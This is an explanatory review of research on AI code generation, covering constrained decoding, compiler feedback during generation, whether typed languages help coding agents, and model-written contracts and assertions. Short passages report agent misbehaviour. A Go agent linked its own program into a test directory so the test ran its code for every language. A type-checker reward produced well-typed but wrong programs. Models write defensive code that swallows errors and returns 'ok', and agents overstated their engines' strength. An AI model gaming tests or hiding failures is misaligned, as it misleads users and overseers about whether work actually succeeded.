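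Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same six models with the same kind of checker but applied the constraints to every program from the start. This time the models did better without constraints in almost every setting. At the lowest of three levels of randomness, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

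The cause was that the checker rejected some valid code. In one exercise, Gemma 2 2B was about to call a helper function `isPalindrome` and define it further down, which TypeScript permits but the checker did not support. After the letters `is`, the checker allowed only names that already existed, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in test for whether a value is not a number, which made the code well-typed but wrong. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. The checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints.

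To test the effect of a complete checker, Biagiola and colleagues enforced only the grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The share of files that exactly matched the expected one rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 40.3% to 41.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model. An 80-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% with or without the constraint because it rarely made syntax errors. When they then forbade the optional space before the equals sign, which doesn't affect a file's meaning, the largest model's score fell to 1.9%. A strong model makes few errors for constraints to prevent, but constraints can still make its output much worse.

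Constrained decoding also needs the model's probabilities for every token. Companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide these, so users can't add constrained decoding themselves, although the companies could.

### Training a model to build the typing derivation

Huang and colleagues object that constrained decoding removes bad answers without teaching the model anything about types. In their example, CodeT5 switches from an undefined variable to `return i` in `firstOdd`. Their system, TyFlow, instead trains the model to choose typing rules, and those choices determine the program.

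A typing derivation is the tree of rules by which a type checker establishes that a program is well-typed. Suppose that the task is to apply a function that returns its Boolean argument unchanged to the value `true`. TyFlow starts from the goal "some program p of some type":

1. The model picks the rule for applying a function. The program must now have the form p₁ p₂, where p₁ is a function and p₂ is a suitable argument.
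2. For p₁ the model picks the rule for defining a function, which leaves the function's body open.
3. For the body it picks the rule for variables. The only variable available is the function's own parameter, x.
4. For p₂ it picks `true`.

Completing the derivation also completes the program. At each step, the model receives the current goal and the variables in scope, so it doesn't have to infer them from the code above.

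Huang and colleagues tested TyFlow only on small models. It eliminated compile errors in SuFu, a little-used research language. A model with 220 million parameters solved 38% of 58 SuFu test tasks at the first attempt, compared with 24% for the same model trained on ordinary program text. A model with 2 billion parameters solved 43% with TyFlow and 29% without it. In Java, TyFlow helped the smaller model solve about one more task and raised the larger model's score from 18% to 23%. About 3% of the Java programs still failed to compile because the compiler enforces rules that TyFlow's type system leaves out, such as the ban on unreachable code.

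These results don't show that the model learned the type system. When Huang and colleagues switched off the checks that discard ill-typed steps, the smaller model solved 24% of the SuFu tasks, no better than with ordinary training, and 74% of its candidate programs didn't compile. The improvement came from the checks, though they worked better with the new format. With its non-compiling programs discarded, the ordinary model solved 31% of the tasks, four tasks fewer than TyFlow.

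### Feedback on partial programs

Generative compilation, developed partly by the same researchers as type-constrained decoding, checks the unfinished file instead of controlling each token. While the model writes, a second process repeatedly tests whether the latest version of the file can still become a valid program. If it can't, the process stops the model and sends it the unfinished code with an error message, and the model starts the file again. This requires only that the model's output arrive piece by piece, as it does from most commercial services.

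The test uses the ordinary compiler. To make this possible, a tool that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues call a sealor turns the unfinished code into a complete program. In the Rust example, the earliest useful moment comes when the model has written `let urgent = tag.` on line 4. Without the dot, `tag` could still grow into a longer name, such as that of a function defined later. With the dot, it can only be the variable from line 2. The sealor produces this:

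```rust
fn format_message(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];
    msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);
    &tag;
    hole_val()
}
```

The software copies the finished lines unchanged. It reduces the unfinished line to `&tag`, which uses the variable without assuming what comes after the dot. It then adds a placeholder for the string that the function must return and closes the brace. The placeholder, `hole_val()`, has a generic signature, so the compiler accepts it as whatever type the context requires. Running it would cause a panic, but nobody runs the sealed program. The compiler rejects the sealed program for the same reason it rejects the full function, which is that `tag` is still in use after the deletion. The software translates the location in the error message back to the model's own text, and the model can then make the copy on line 2.

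Constrained decoding could not produce that repair, because the model could not go back to line 2. It would block the dot without giving the model an explanation, and the model would have to continue line 4 with some name that begins with `tag`.

For unfinished code, a check is complete if it never rejects text that could still become valid, and sound if it never accepts a dead end, meaning text that no continuation can make valid. For languages with rich type rules, no algorithm can always do both, so the designer has to choose. Constrained decoding needs soundness because the model can't take back an accepted token, so it can't recover from a single accepted dead end. In generative compilation, the model can rewrite anything. If the check misses a dead end, a later check or the final compilation will catch it, and the model will only have wasted some text. A false alarm is worse because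 it leads the model to repair code that was right. The sealor is therefore designed to put completeness first.

This makes it lenient wherever later code might resolve a problem. For example, Rust rejects a loop that gives away a variable's value unless the loop stores a new value before its next pass. In an unfinished loop, the model may not have written that line yet, so the sealor ends the loop with a deliberate panic. The panic rules out a second pass, so the compiler reports no error. The software also suppresses errors about functions that don't exist yet, the case in which the TypeScript checker forced the model to use `isNaN`.

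Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that their sealor for a small model of Rust never rejects code that can still become valid. They also proved that it rejects all code that can no longer become valid, provided the code stops right after a complete statement. Both theorems cover only the verdict, not the wording of the error message. For the full language, they give informal arguments backed by tests. The Rust sealor has about 5,000 lines of code, and the parts of the compiler it reuses have about 600,000.

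### Early feedback compared with late feedback

The experiment tested seven models, from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash to an open model with 9 billion parameters, on two kinds of task. The first was translating C libraries into Rust, one file at a time. From a benchmark of 100 libraries, the researchers kept the 20 that Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex had failed to translate without compiler feedback. The second was completing 30 small programs that use libraries whose interfaces had changed in the previous six months. In both, the models filled in functions with fixed signatures, and the prompts forbade `unsafe`.

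Each model did the tasks in three ways: without feedback, with feedback after each finished file, and with generative compilation, which gives feedback during writing. The two feedback methods allowed the same total number of attempts, 20 for translation and 15 for the changed libraries. Generative compilation could interrupt the model up to ten times before falling back on feedback after the finished file. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the share of outputs that failed to compile was 65.9% without feedback, 20.7% with feedback after each file, and 13.1% with generative compilation.

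The average pass rate works out at 26% without compiler feedback, 60% with late feedback and 63% with early feedback, so most of the improvement came from using the compiler at all. Early feedback left fewer compile errors than late feedback in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task and tied in the other, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. Its effect on correctness was smaller and less consistent. Kimi K2.7 Code's pass rate on translation rose from 39.9% to 53.9% when it got early feedback as well, but the 9-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the changed libraries fell from 48.3% to 41.7%. Weak models often wrote the same faulty beginning again after an interruption.

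To measure the delay, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues replayed 961 files with compile errors at 50 tokens per second, about as fast as current models write. They compared the line where the compiler located the first error with the point where each method would have reported it.

| Method | Median delay | Average point of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Generative compilation | 3 lines | 33% of the file |
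| Checking after each finished function | 14 lines | 40% of the file |
| Compiling the finished file | 89 lines | 100% of the file |

In a quarter of the files, generative compilation reported the error exactly where the compiler later placed it. The average delay was 27.7 lines, much longer than the median, because the check is lenient about missing names. In the slowest quarter of cases, about 90% of the errors involved a name, import or function that the model might still have defined further down. A simpler option is to check each function as soon as it is finished (the middle row of the table). This catches errors later than the sealor does, but on average still before the file is half written.

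Early reports were also shorter, with an average of 5.5 error messages against 13.8 for reports on finished files. On the translation task, reports on finished files sometimes contained several hundred messages. About 65% of early reports contained only one or two distinct messages, compared with 40% of reports on finished files. In one run, Opus 4.8 borrowed from a temporary value that Rust would delete at the end of the statement. The report arrived on line 4 of a 32-line function, and in the next attempt the model stored the value in a variable first.

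A report on a finished file covers all its errors at once, and late feedback repaired more outputs over the first three rounds. Early feedback, with its shorter reports, was ahead from the fourth round on. It also took less time, adding an average of 135 seconds per task, compared with 233 for late feedback, although it saved no time with Opus 4.8. The experiment didn't separate the effect of reporting errors sooner from the effect of giving the model fewer messages to read, so either could explain the gain.

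### Compiling and being right

The results for Opus 4.8 on translation separate two kinds of failure. The middle row follows from the other two because a program has to compile before it can pass a test.

| Opus 4.8, C to Rust | No feedback | After the file | During writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Compiles but fails the tests | 16.2% | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| Passes the tests | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |

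Feedback given after the model finished a file removed compile errors and raised the share of correct programs from 32.0% to 61.0%. Feedback given while the model was still writing removed about two thirds of the remaining compile errors, but raised the share of correct programs by only 1.3 percentage points.

Among the programs that compiled, 66% passed the tests without feedback, 66% with late feedback and 64% with early feedback. So programs that compiled only after error messages were about as likely to be right as those that compiled unaided. The messages didn't lead the model to write wrong code just to satisfy the compiler.

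So as correct programs became more common, wrong programs that compile did too, rising from 16 to 35 in 100. These are more dangerous than programs that don't compile, because they can be run and look finished. In this experiment, only the tests exposed them.

The figure of 35 in 100 is high because the researchers picked the hardest libraries. On the tasks with changed libraries, every program that Opus 4.8 wrote with early feedback compiled, but 13 in 100 failed the tests. Each of these tasks had only about three tests, so some of the programs that passed may also be wrong.

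Training a model only to pass the type checker can even widen the gap between compiling and passing tests. Biagiola and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B further, rewarding programs that passed their type checker whether or not they worked. When the model then wrote HumanEval programs without constraints, the share that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but the share that passed the tests fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. They attribute the fall to the reward, which favoured well-typed programs that were wrong. The test pass rate of Qwen2.5 32B, trained the same way, fell only from 82.3% to 82.0%.

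## Whether typed languages help coding agents in practice

A model writes more working programs when it receives a compiler's error messages, but this doesn't settle which language it should use, because a model writing plain Python has no type errors to repair before it can run the tests. One side holds that static types stop a model's mistakes before they become bugs that only a test or a user would find. The other holds that types use tokens and time and catch few mistakes that a test run would miss. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh gives the two positions as slogans: "Static typing prevents AI hallucination bugs!" and "No, skipping type annotations saves tokens!"

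### A small version of Git in 13 languages

In March 2026 Endoh had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build a small version of Git using Opus 4.6. Git is the program most developers use to record changes to their code. In the first phase, the agent started from an empty directory and wrote four commands, such as `add` and `commit`. In the second, it added four more, such as `diff` and `checkout`. For each phase, Endoh gave it a specification and a test script and told it to make the tests pass.

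Endoh tried 13 languages, plus Python with the type checker mypy and Ruby with the type checker Steep. Each of the 15 setups went through both phases 20 times, for a total of 600 runs. In the table below, a dynamic language is one that checks types only while the program runs.

| Setup | Typing | Average time | Average cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | Dynamic | 73 s | $0.36 | 219 |
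| Python | Dynamic | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| JavaScript | Dynamic | 81 s | $0.39 | 248 |
| Go | Static | 102 s | $0.50 | 324 |
| Java | Static | 115 s | $0.50 | 303 |
| Rust | Static | 114 s | $0.54 | 303 |
| Perl | Dynamic | 130 s | $0.55 | 315 |
| Python with mypy | Checker added | 125 s | $0.57 | 326 |
| OCaml | Static | 128 s | $0.58 | 216 |
| Lua | Dynamic | 144 s | $0.58 | 398 |
| Scheme | Dynamic | 131 s | $0.60 | 310 |
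| TypeScript | Static | 133 s | $0.62 | 310 |
| C | Static | 156 s | $0.74 | 517 |
| Haskell | Static | 174 s | $0.74 | 224 |
| Ruby with Steep | Checker added | 187 s | $0.84 | 304 |

Endoh concludes that statically typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. The table supports the narrower claim that three very popular dynamic languages did best. Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamic, but they cost more than Go, Java and Rust. The upper figure of 2.6 matches the time for Ruby with the Steep type checker. No static language cost more than about 2.1 times as much as Ruby.

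Much of the gap also arose in the first phase, where OCaml took 81 seconds and Ruby took 33. In the second phase, OCaml took 47 seconds and Ruby took 40. Endoh points out that some languages need configuration files before any code can run, which would slow down a new project. This can't be the whole explanation, since Perl and Lua sped up just as sharply in the second phase and normally don't need them.

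Only three of the 600 runs failed the tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell. The Rust failures came from the test script, because one test looked for the program in a directory where there was nothing to run. The Rust programs pass every test when the script runs the right file. An agent working in Go later got around the fault by putting a link to its own program in that directory, so from then on the test ran the Go program whatever the language. Endoh remarked that Rust and Haskell are both typed languages with unusual concepts, but allowed that this might be a coincidence. In one of the failed runs the agent had complained that the tests were wrong, which Endoh took for a hallucination.

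Two other tests passed regardless of the value they were meant to check, and many of the programs left out large parts of the specification. The near-perfect pass rates are therefore poor evidence that the programs were correct in any language. The times and costs are informative, but only about programs of 200 to 500 lines that nobody had to maintain. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and received six months of free Claude access from Anthropic, agrees that static types may be worthwhile in larger code.

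### Harder programs and more effort

The pattern was weaker on a harder task. In a later experiment in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a decoder for the compression format zstd from its published specification, without access to the internet or the tests used to score it. At the medium effort setting, programs in dynamic languages again tended to be cheaper and more correct. At the highest setting, the order was mixed, and a couple of static languages did best.

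The same model then wrote a version of the document converter Pandoc, with some tests supplied and others held back for scoring. On this task, neither cost nor correctness depended much on whether the language was statically typed. Popular languages did somewhat better than obscure ones on both tasks.

A language's rank can depend on a single detail. At medium effort, 36 of 40 zstd decoders in Clojure, a dynamic language, failed tests because they used a conversion to bytes that throws an exception for values from 128 to 255. At the highest effort, only 5 of 40 failed this way. Clojure did much better on Pandoc, mainly because the mistake didn't come up in that task.

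### Where the extra tokens go

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, looked for the causes. Five models tackled the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. They could see all the tests, and had at most 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. Wu and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the logarithm of the tokens a run produced depends on the problem and the language. This gives each language's cost relative to Python on the same problem:

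| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

All the differences from Python are statistically significant except Gemma's for Java and Rust. Success rates varied little with the language, except that Gemma solved 62% of the problems in OCaml and at least 82% in each of the other languages.

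Longer code explains almost none of the OCaml penalty. For the three open models (the first three in the table), the median finished program was 272 tokens in OCaml and 190 in Python, while the median run produced 6,706 tokens in total in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. The 82-token difference in program length is about 2% of the 4,158-token difference in total output. Endoh's table is consistent with this, since the OCaml and Haskell programs were among the shortest but cost more than average to produce.

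Repairs accounted for most of the rest of the OCaml penalty. Of Gemma's failed OCaml programs, 92% failed because they didn't compile. On one problem, Gemma was stuck for 14 rounds and resubmitted earlier attempts unchanged. Then it found the error, and the same algorithm compiled and passed every test. The compile failures on this problem came from Gemma's weak command of OCaml rather than from a wrong algorithm.

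Scarce training data is the obvious reason for that, but probably not the only one. The Stack v2, a public collection of code, has about 200 gigabytes each of Java and Python, 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml, and Wu and colleagues suppose that the companies' private collections are similar. If so, the models were trained on about as much Java as Python, yet Java cost 18% to 34% more than Python with four of the five models. Something other than scarce data must explain that difference, perhaps types, longer code or the extra compile step. With GPT-5.5, OCaml cost no more than Java, so a language's rarity seems to matter less for a stronger model.

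The toolchain, meaning the compiler and the tools around it, also creates work for the agent. Wu and colleagues supplied working build files for Rust and OCaml, which removed the setup work that may have slowed Endoh's first phase. Even so, about 10% of GPT-5.5's steps in OCaml involved confusion about files, builds or test output, compared with 1% in Python.

Agents also sometimes used Python to work out a solution that they had to write in a typed language, so part of the bill for a typed language can be for Python code. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones. Sonnet once spent 23 turns exploring a problem in Python and then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt.

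Gemma also wasted time in Python. It solved one problem on its second turn, then kept rewriting the solution until time ran out, without ever running the supplied tests.

Which language uses fewer tokens also depends on the choice of average. Sonnet's typical run used fewer tokens in Python than in Rust on the same problem. But its total output, including failed runs, was 6,099 tokens per solved problem in Python and 4,534 in Rust. A few very long runs dominate these totals, so they are weak evidence for Rust, but those runs still add to the user's bill.

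### Chess engines in 17 languages

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) studied larger programs. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write 34 chess engines in 17 languages, including COBOL and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language. Acher and Jézéquel then estimated the engines' strength from games, using the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the available points.

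Static typing did not consistently go with higher ratings. The only engines rated above 1,900 were in Java and Rust, but the best Ruby engine, at 1,753, rated well above both C engines, at 1,440 and 1,402. Two Java engines from different sessions were almost 600 points apart.

A chess engine's strength depends heavily on how many positions it can examine per second, and the fastest C engine examined about 100 times as many as a Python one. An agent translated the best Java engine into Rust and COBOL, keeping the design. The Rust version had a rating of 1,922 and the COBOL version 1,404. COBOL programs also declare the types of their data, so the gap has more to do with how fast the programs run than with errors a type checker caught.

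At a uniform price per token, engines in mainstream languages cost a median of about $40, compared with $60 to $480 for those in COBOL and Brainfuck. Cost was more closely related to the number of rounds of testing than to the language.

The quality of those tests mattered a great deal. The agents mostly overestimated their engines' strength, often by hundreds of points, because they tested them with too few games, played too fast. Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on one C engine with the same model, changing only how the agent measured strength. The engine's rating rose from 1,415 to 1,798, for about $30. This was a single run, but the gain is larger than the difference between many of the languages.

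Acher and Jézéquel decline to rank languages by their effect because the model's knowledge of each language, the budget, the features the model chose to build and luck all varied along with the language. Most languages also had only one to three sessions.

### The same language with and without a type checker

Holding the language fixed removes most of these confounds. Endoh did this on a small scale by adding type checkers to Python and Ruby. Python with mypy took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as plain Python, and Ruby with Steep took 2.0 to 3.2 times as long as plain Ruby. TypeScript and JavaScript, which cost $0.62 and $0.39, are nearly a third such pair. InfoQ (2026) attributes the overhead partly to the model's extra reasoning about types. The agent also had more to do with mypy, since the Python programs grew from 235 lines to 326 and the number of exchanges with the model rose from about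 13 to 21.

Meta's team for Pyrefly, a Python type checker, got a more favourable result with existing code. Pyrefly's *Talk: Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* describes agents that worked on programming tasks with and without a checker, and whose solutions had to pass tests. On one set of tasks, taken from Meta's own code, most of which has type annotations, the checker raised the success rate from 79.6% to 83.9%, with 21% fewer steps and 14% less time, according to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap*.

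The other set was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects such as Django, where few functions have type annotations. The checker made no meaningful difference there. It reported errors in code near the task, and the agents worked on those instead of the assigned bug. The two sets also used different models and different checkers, so the amount of annotation may not be the only reason the results differed.

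How the errors reached the model also mattered. Models did not use a type checker when told that one was available, so the team's software ran it after every edit and reported the errors in a separate message. When the checker ran only once, at the end, the models never went back to fix anything.

Endoh's result and Meta's are compatible. Endoh's agent had to write every annotation itself, for a program it could already make pass the tests without them, so the checker could only add work. At Meta, people had already written the annotations, and the agent could use them to navigate code it had never seen. Types may therefore hinder an agent writing a new 200-line program but help one working in a codebase that already has them, though no experiment here follows a single project from new program to large typed codebase.

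### Large codebases and undetected bugs

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a case study of one developer working on a large project in daily use at the electronics manufacturer Pegatron. The developer used Claude Opus for 28 days and the open model GLM for 28 days. Fault repairs made up 45.9% of commits (saved changes) with Claude and 74.9% with GLM, and the odds that a commit was a repair were 2.6 to 4.9 times higher with GLM at every level of task difficulty.

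The developer also switched from Claude Code to another agent, Opencode, between the two periods, so the model alone may not explain the rise. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of types. But if the choice of model and tools can change the repair rate this much, a modest benefit from types would be hard to detect in a real project.

Research on code written by people is also inconclusive. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026) cites an estimate that TypeScript's type checker could have prevented about 15% of JavaScript bugs, and a study that found similar bug rates in the two languages. Both can be true, because other differences between projects could easily hide an effect of that size.

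None of these experiments with agents measured how many bugs remain in a program after it passes its checks. Endoh measured time and cost, Wu and colleagues measured tokens and test results, Acher and Jézéquel measured playing strength and cost, and Meta's team measured tasks solved, steps and time. Peng and colleagues counted repairs, which cover only the bugs that somebody noticed. If static types mainly prevent errors on paths that no test reaches, these measurements would include any extra time, tokens and money spent on types but leave out most of the benefit.

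Such figures leave out the cost of finding and fixing undetected errors, as the Pandoc experiment illustrates. A brief search afterwards found memory errors, such as reading past the end of a table, in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. Safe Rust prevents a program from silently reading memory like this. Finding and repairing all these errors would probably have made the C and C++ versions more expensive than the Rust one.

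## Assertions at the entry and exit of functions

Types can prevent only the errors that a type can describe, whereas an assertion can check almost any condition that a program can compute.

### Design by contract

Hoare used entry and exit assertions for proofs. Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the Eiffel programming language, made them part of everyday programming. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) offers guidelines for making object-oriented software more reliable. The method treats a function as a supplier and the code that calls it as a client, each with obligations to the other. An introduction from Eiffel compares this to an airline ticket. The passenger must pay, arrive on time and bring only acceptable baggage, and in return reaches Chicago.

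This Python function moves money between two accounts, with balances in whole cents:

```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    assert 0 < amount <= source.balance               # entry
    total = source.balance + target.balance
    source.balance -= amount
    target.balance += amount
    assert source.balance + target.balance == total   # exit
```

The caller of a function that transfers money between accounts must ensure that the amount is positive and that the source account can cover it. In return, the function must not create or destroy money. A contract can also include invariants, which are conditions on the data that must hold before and after every operation. For example, all the balances should add up to the money the bank holds. This is briefly false when only one of the two accounts has been updated, which the contract allows.

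A failed assertion also shows which code to repair. According to the Eiffel tutorial, a failed entry assertion means a bug in the caller, while a failed exit assertion or invariant means a bug in the function. If the entry assertion of `transfer` fails, an agent should therefore look at the caller and leave `transfer` unchanged.

Assigning blame this way is only as reliable as the contract. The exit assertion above is weak, since a `transfer` that did nothing would pass it. A stronger one would also require the source balance to fall by the amount. But that assertion fails when a caller passes the same account twice, because the balance does not change. Under the rule, this is a bug in `transfer` unless an entry assertion requires two different accounts, which would make it a bug in the caller.

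According to the tutorial, contracts should not be used to check for users' mistakes. A user typing a negative amount is not evidence of a bug, so the program should check for this with an ordinary `if` and ask again.

### What a passed assertion guarantees

When an enabled assertion passes, its condition was true at that point in that run. This doesn't show that the condition holds for inputs nobody has run, or later in the same run, when other code may have changed the balances.

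Java skips assertions unless someone starts the program with the option `-ea`, and Python removes them under the option `-O`. A team that tests with assertions on and releases with them off has no guarantee that the asserted conditions hold in production. The program may also behave differently. The line `assert queue.pop() == expected` removes an item from the queue as well as checking it, so with assertions off the item stays in the queue.

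Speed is the usual reason for switching assertions off. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list of a million elements in about 20 comparisons, but an entry assertion that checks whether the list is sorted needs 999,999 comparisons.

When an assertion fails, the program stops instead of silently returning a wrong result. For a bank transfer this is nearly always better. But a text editor that stops because its word count is wrong may lose the user's unsaved work, which is worse than a wrong word count. Stopping also doesn't undo changes the program has already made. The exit assertion in `transfer` runs after the balances have changed, so the program needs a way to reverse those changes, such as a database transaction.

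### What assertions express well and badly

An ordinary type can require `amount` to be an integer, but it can't relate the amount to a balance. An assertion can check how values relate to each other, whether a list is in order, or whether a total stays the same. An incomplete condition still lets wrong programs through, as "odd or -1" did for `firstOdd`.

It is much harder to assert that nothing else changed. If `transfer` also erased the customer's address, both its assertions would still pass. To detect this, the function would have to copy all the data it could reach, then compare the copy with the data at exit.

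Conditions that depend on earlier calls are also awkward to express as assertions. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a stack, where `pop` should return whatever `push` last added (*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, 2023). This involves two calls, so an assertion in either function needs an extra variable to record what happened in the other. An exit assertion can check how long a function took by comparing clock readings, but it runs only when the function returns, so it can't detect a function that hangs.

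A function can't check some conditions from the inside. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) discusses a helper function from an AI-generated project that reads four bytes from a memory address. This is safe only if four readable bytes exist there, but the function can't test for that because an address in C doesn't include the length of the memory it points to. In the paper's system, a model proposes an entry condition and a solver searches for inputs that satisfy it but still cause an error. The model first proposed that the address must not be null. The solver found a non-null address with fewer than four readable bytes after it. The model uses such counterexamples to strengthen the condition, and the system then checks whether the function's callers meet it, without running the program.

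### How often contracts written by models are right

An exit assertion can cause false alarms by rejecting correct results, or let bugs through by accepting wrong ones. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) illustrates both mistakes with a function that returns the largest number in a list. If the assertion also requires the result to be at least 0, it rejects the correct answer -2 for [-5, -2, -10]. If it only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, it accepts the wrong answer 20 for [5, 2, 10].

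Endres and colleagues tested exit assertions that GPT-4 wrote for 164 short Python problems. GPT-4 saw only a description of each function. The researchers counted an assertion as true if a correct program passed it on every test input, then tried the true assertions on faulty programs to see whether they caught the faults.

| What GPT-4 had to describe | Assertions true of the correct program | Faulty programs that a true assertion caught, on average |
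|---|---|---|
| The whole function | 63% | 85% |
| One aspect of it | 77% | 52% |

Weaker assertions were more often true but caught fewer errors. In a sample of 900 assertions about one aspect, 47% checked the result's type. These caught 27% of the faulty programs on average, while assertions that equated part of the result with another expression caught 89%.

Endres and colleagues then tested assertions written by GPT-4 and the open model StarChat on 525 historical bugs in Java projects. The assertions caught 64 of the bugs, or 12%. One bug was in a text formatter whose documentation gave a maximum line width. GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line exceeded that width, and the faulty version failed it.

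The experiment favored the assertions because the researchers ran tests already known to trigger the bugs and used the repaired code to discard false assertions. A developer still looking for a bug has neither such tests nor the repaired code. In the best setup, only 39% of GPT-4's assertions compiled and held on the repaired code, so without this filtering, many assertion failures would have been false alarms.

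Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, replaced the known tests with CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break an assertion. When GPT-5 wrote only exit assertions for the same 164 problems, 87% passed the ordinary tests, but only 13% survived a one-minute search by CrossHair. Most failures involved inputs the functions were not meant to accept. When GPT-5 also wrote entry assertions, 81% of its contracts survived the search.

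One of their examples is a function that turns a time of day into the angles of a clock's hands and gives a wrong angle from 12:00 onwards. GPT-5's exit assertion required every angle to be at least 0 and less than 360 degrees. With only this assertion, CrossHair reported a failure at -1 hours, which is not a bug because no such time exists. With an entry assertion that limited inputs to valid times, CrossHair reported the failure at 12:00.

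Richter and Wehrheim also tried 31 real bugs from solutions to programming puzzles and course exercises. CrossHair found 14 with complete contracts from any of three models, but only three to five with exit assertions alone. It could confirm only 19 with contracts written by people, so the models' contracts were not the main limit. A single contract exposed the bug less often, in 35% to 39% of cases.

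One contract failed because a reference program didn't match its own documentation. A square-root function was documented as having an error smaller than a chosen tolerance, but its code also allowed an error equal to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25, the function returned 1.5 as the square root of 2, and 1.5² is 2.25, which is off by exactly 0.25. The failed assertion doesn't show whether the code or the documentation should be changed.

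Models still leave out conditions. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote the entry assertion as `True`, which accepts every input, although the task stated several constraints. Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models on 40 tasks, and none wrote a correct contract for every task. The models did better on entry assertions than on exit assertions. Automatically generated tests also exposed wrong contracts that the handwritten tests had accepted, which suggests that experiments with few tests overestimate how often contracts are right. The newest models in the study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

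A contract can also guide the model that writes the code. In the method of *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026), a model writes a contract, audits it against the task and repairs it before any code exists. The contract therefore can't be based on a bug in the program, though both can still be based on the same misreading of the task.

### Whether generated code enforces its entry conditions

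*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs written by models reject inputs that break their entry conditions. With standard prompts, five open models solved 75% to 82% of 364 short problems on valid inputs, but satisfied none of the contracts. When the prompt stated the conditions, the share of contracts they satisfied rose to between 23% and 41%.

The figure of zero means less than it seems, because the standard prompts often left out the conditions, and under design by contract the caller is responsible for meeting them anyway. The second result is more worrying, because those models were given the conditions in writing.

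Examples helped more than descriptions. In *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?*, an earlier version of the work, Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) added one forbidden input per condition to the prompt. On one set of problems, the share of conditions that Qwen3 14B enforced rose from 28% to 88%, while its success on valid inputs fell from 78.9% to 77.8%. Phi-4's success on valid inputs fell further, from 72.2% to 67.1%. The examples came from the same generator as the test inputs, which probably made the improvement look larger than it would be on unfamiliar violations.

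### Defensive code that hides failures

Models often write checks of another kind, which keep the program running when something goes wrong. In this style, `transfer` might look like this:

```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    try:
        source.balance -= amount
        target.balance += amount
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Transfer failed")
    return "ok"
```

Suppose the caller looked up the target account, found nothing and passed `None`, Python's empty value. The function takes the money from the source, and the next line raises an exception because `None` has no balance. The function catches the exception and returns "ok", so the money has left the source without reaching the target, and the caller doesn't know that the transfer failed. The version with assertions would stop while computing the total, before moving any money.

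*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* describes a similar function that reads a number from a database and returns 0 after any error. If the number is a price, a brief connection failure makes the product free. Tests may miss even a misspelt table name, because the function still returns a number. The post attributes such code to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, because it penalises crashes and failed tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) also suspected this training when he wrote on X that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions". In *LLMs are mortally terrified of exceptions*, a Hacker News thread that the user nought started about Karpathy's post, the programmer Simon Willison objected that such code is full of paths that have never run.

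Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, tried to measure the habit with a scanner for code that conceals failures. It found 0.435 serious cases per file in 955 files attributed to AI, and 0.242 per file in 955 files written by people and matched by language and size. The clearest difference was in exception handling, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Unsupervised background tasks went the other way, with 80 findings in the AI files and 96 in the human ones. Parris built the scanner to find patterns he expected from AI, and some of the code it flags is deliberate. The two groups may also contain different kinds of software. The result supports the complaint that models hide failures more often than people do, but Parris didn't test whether training is the cause.

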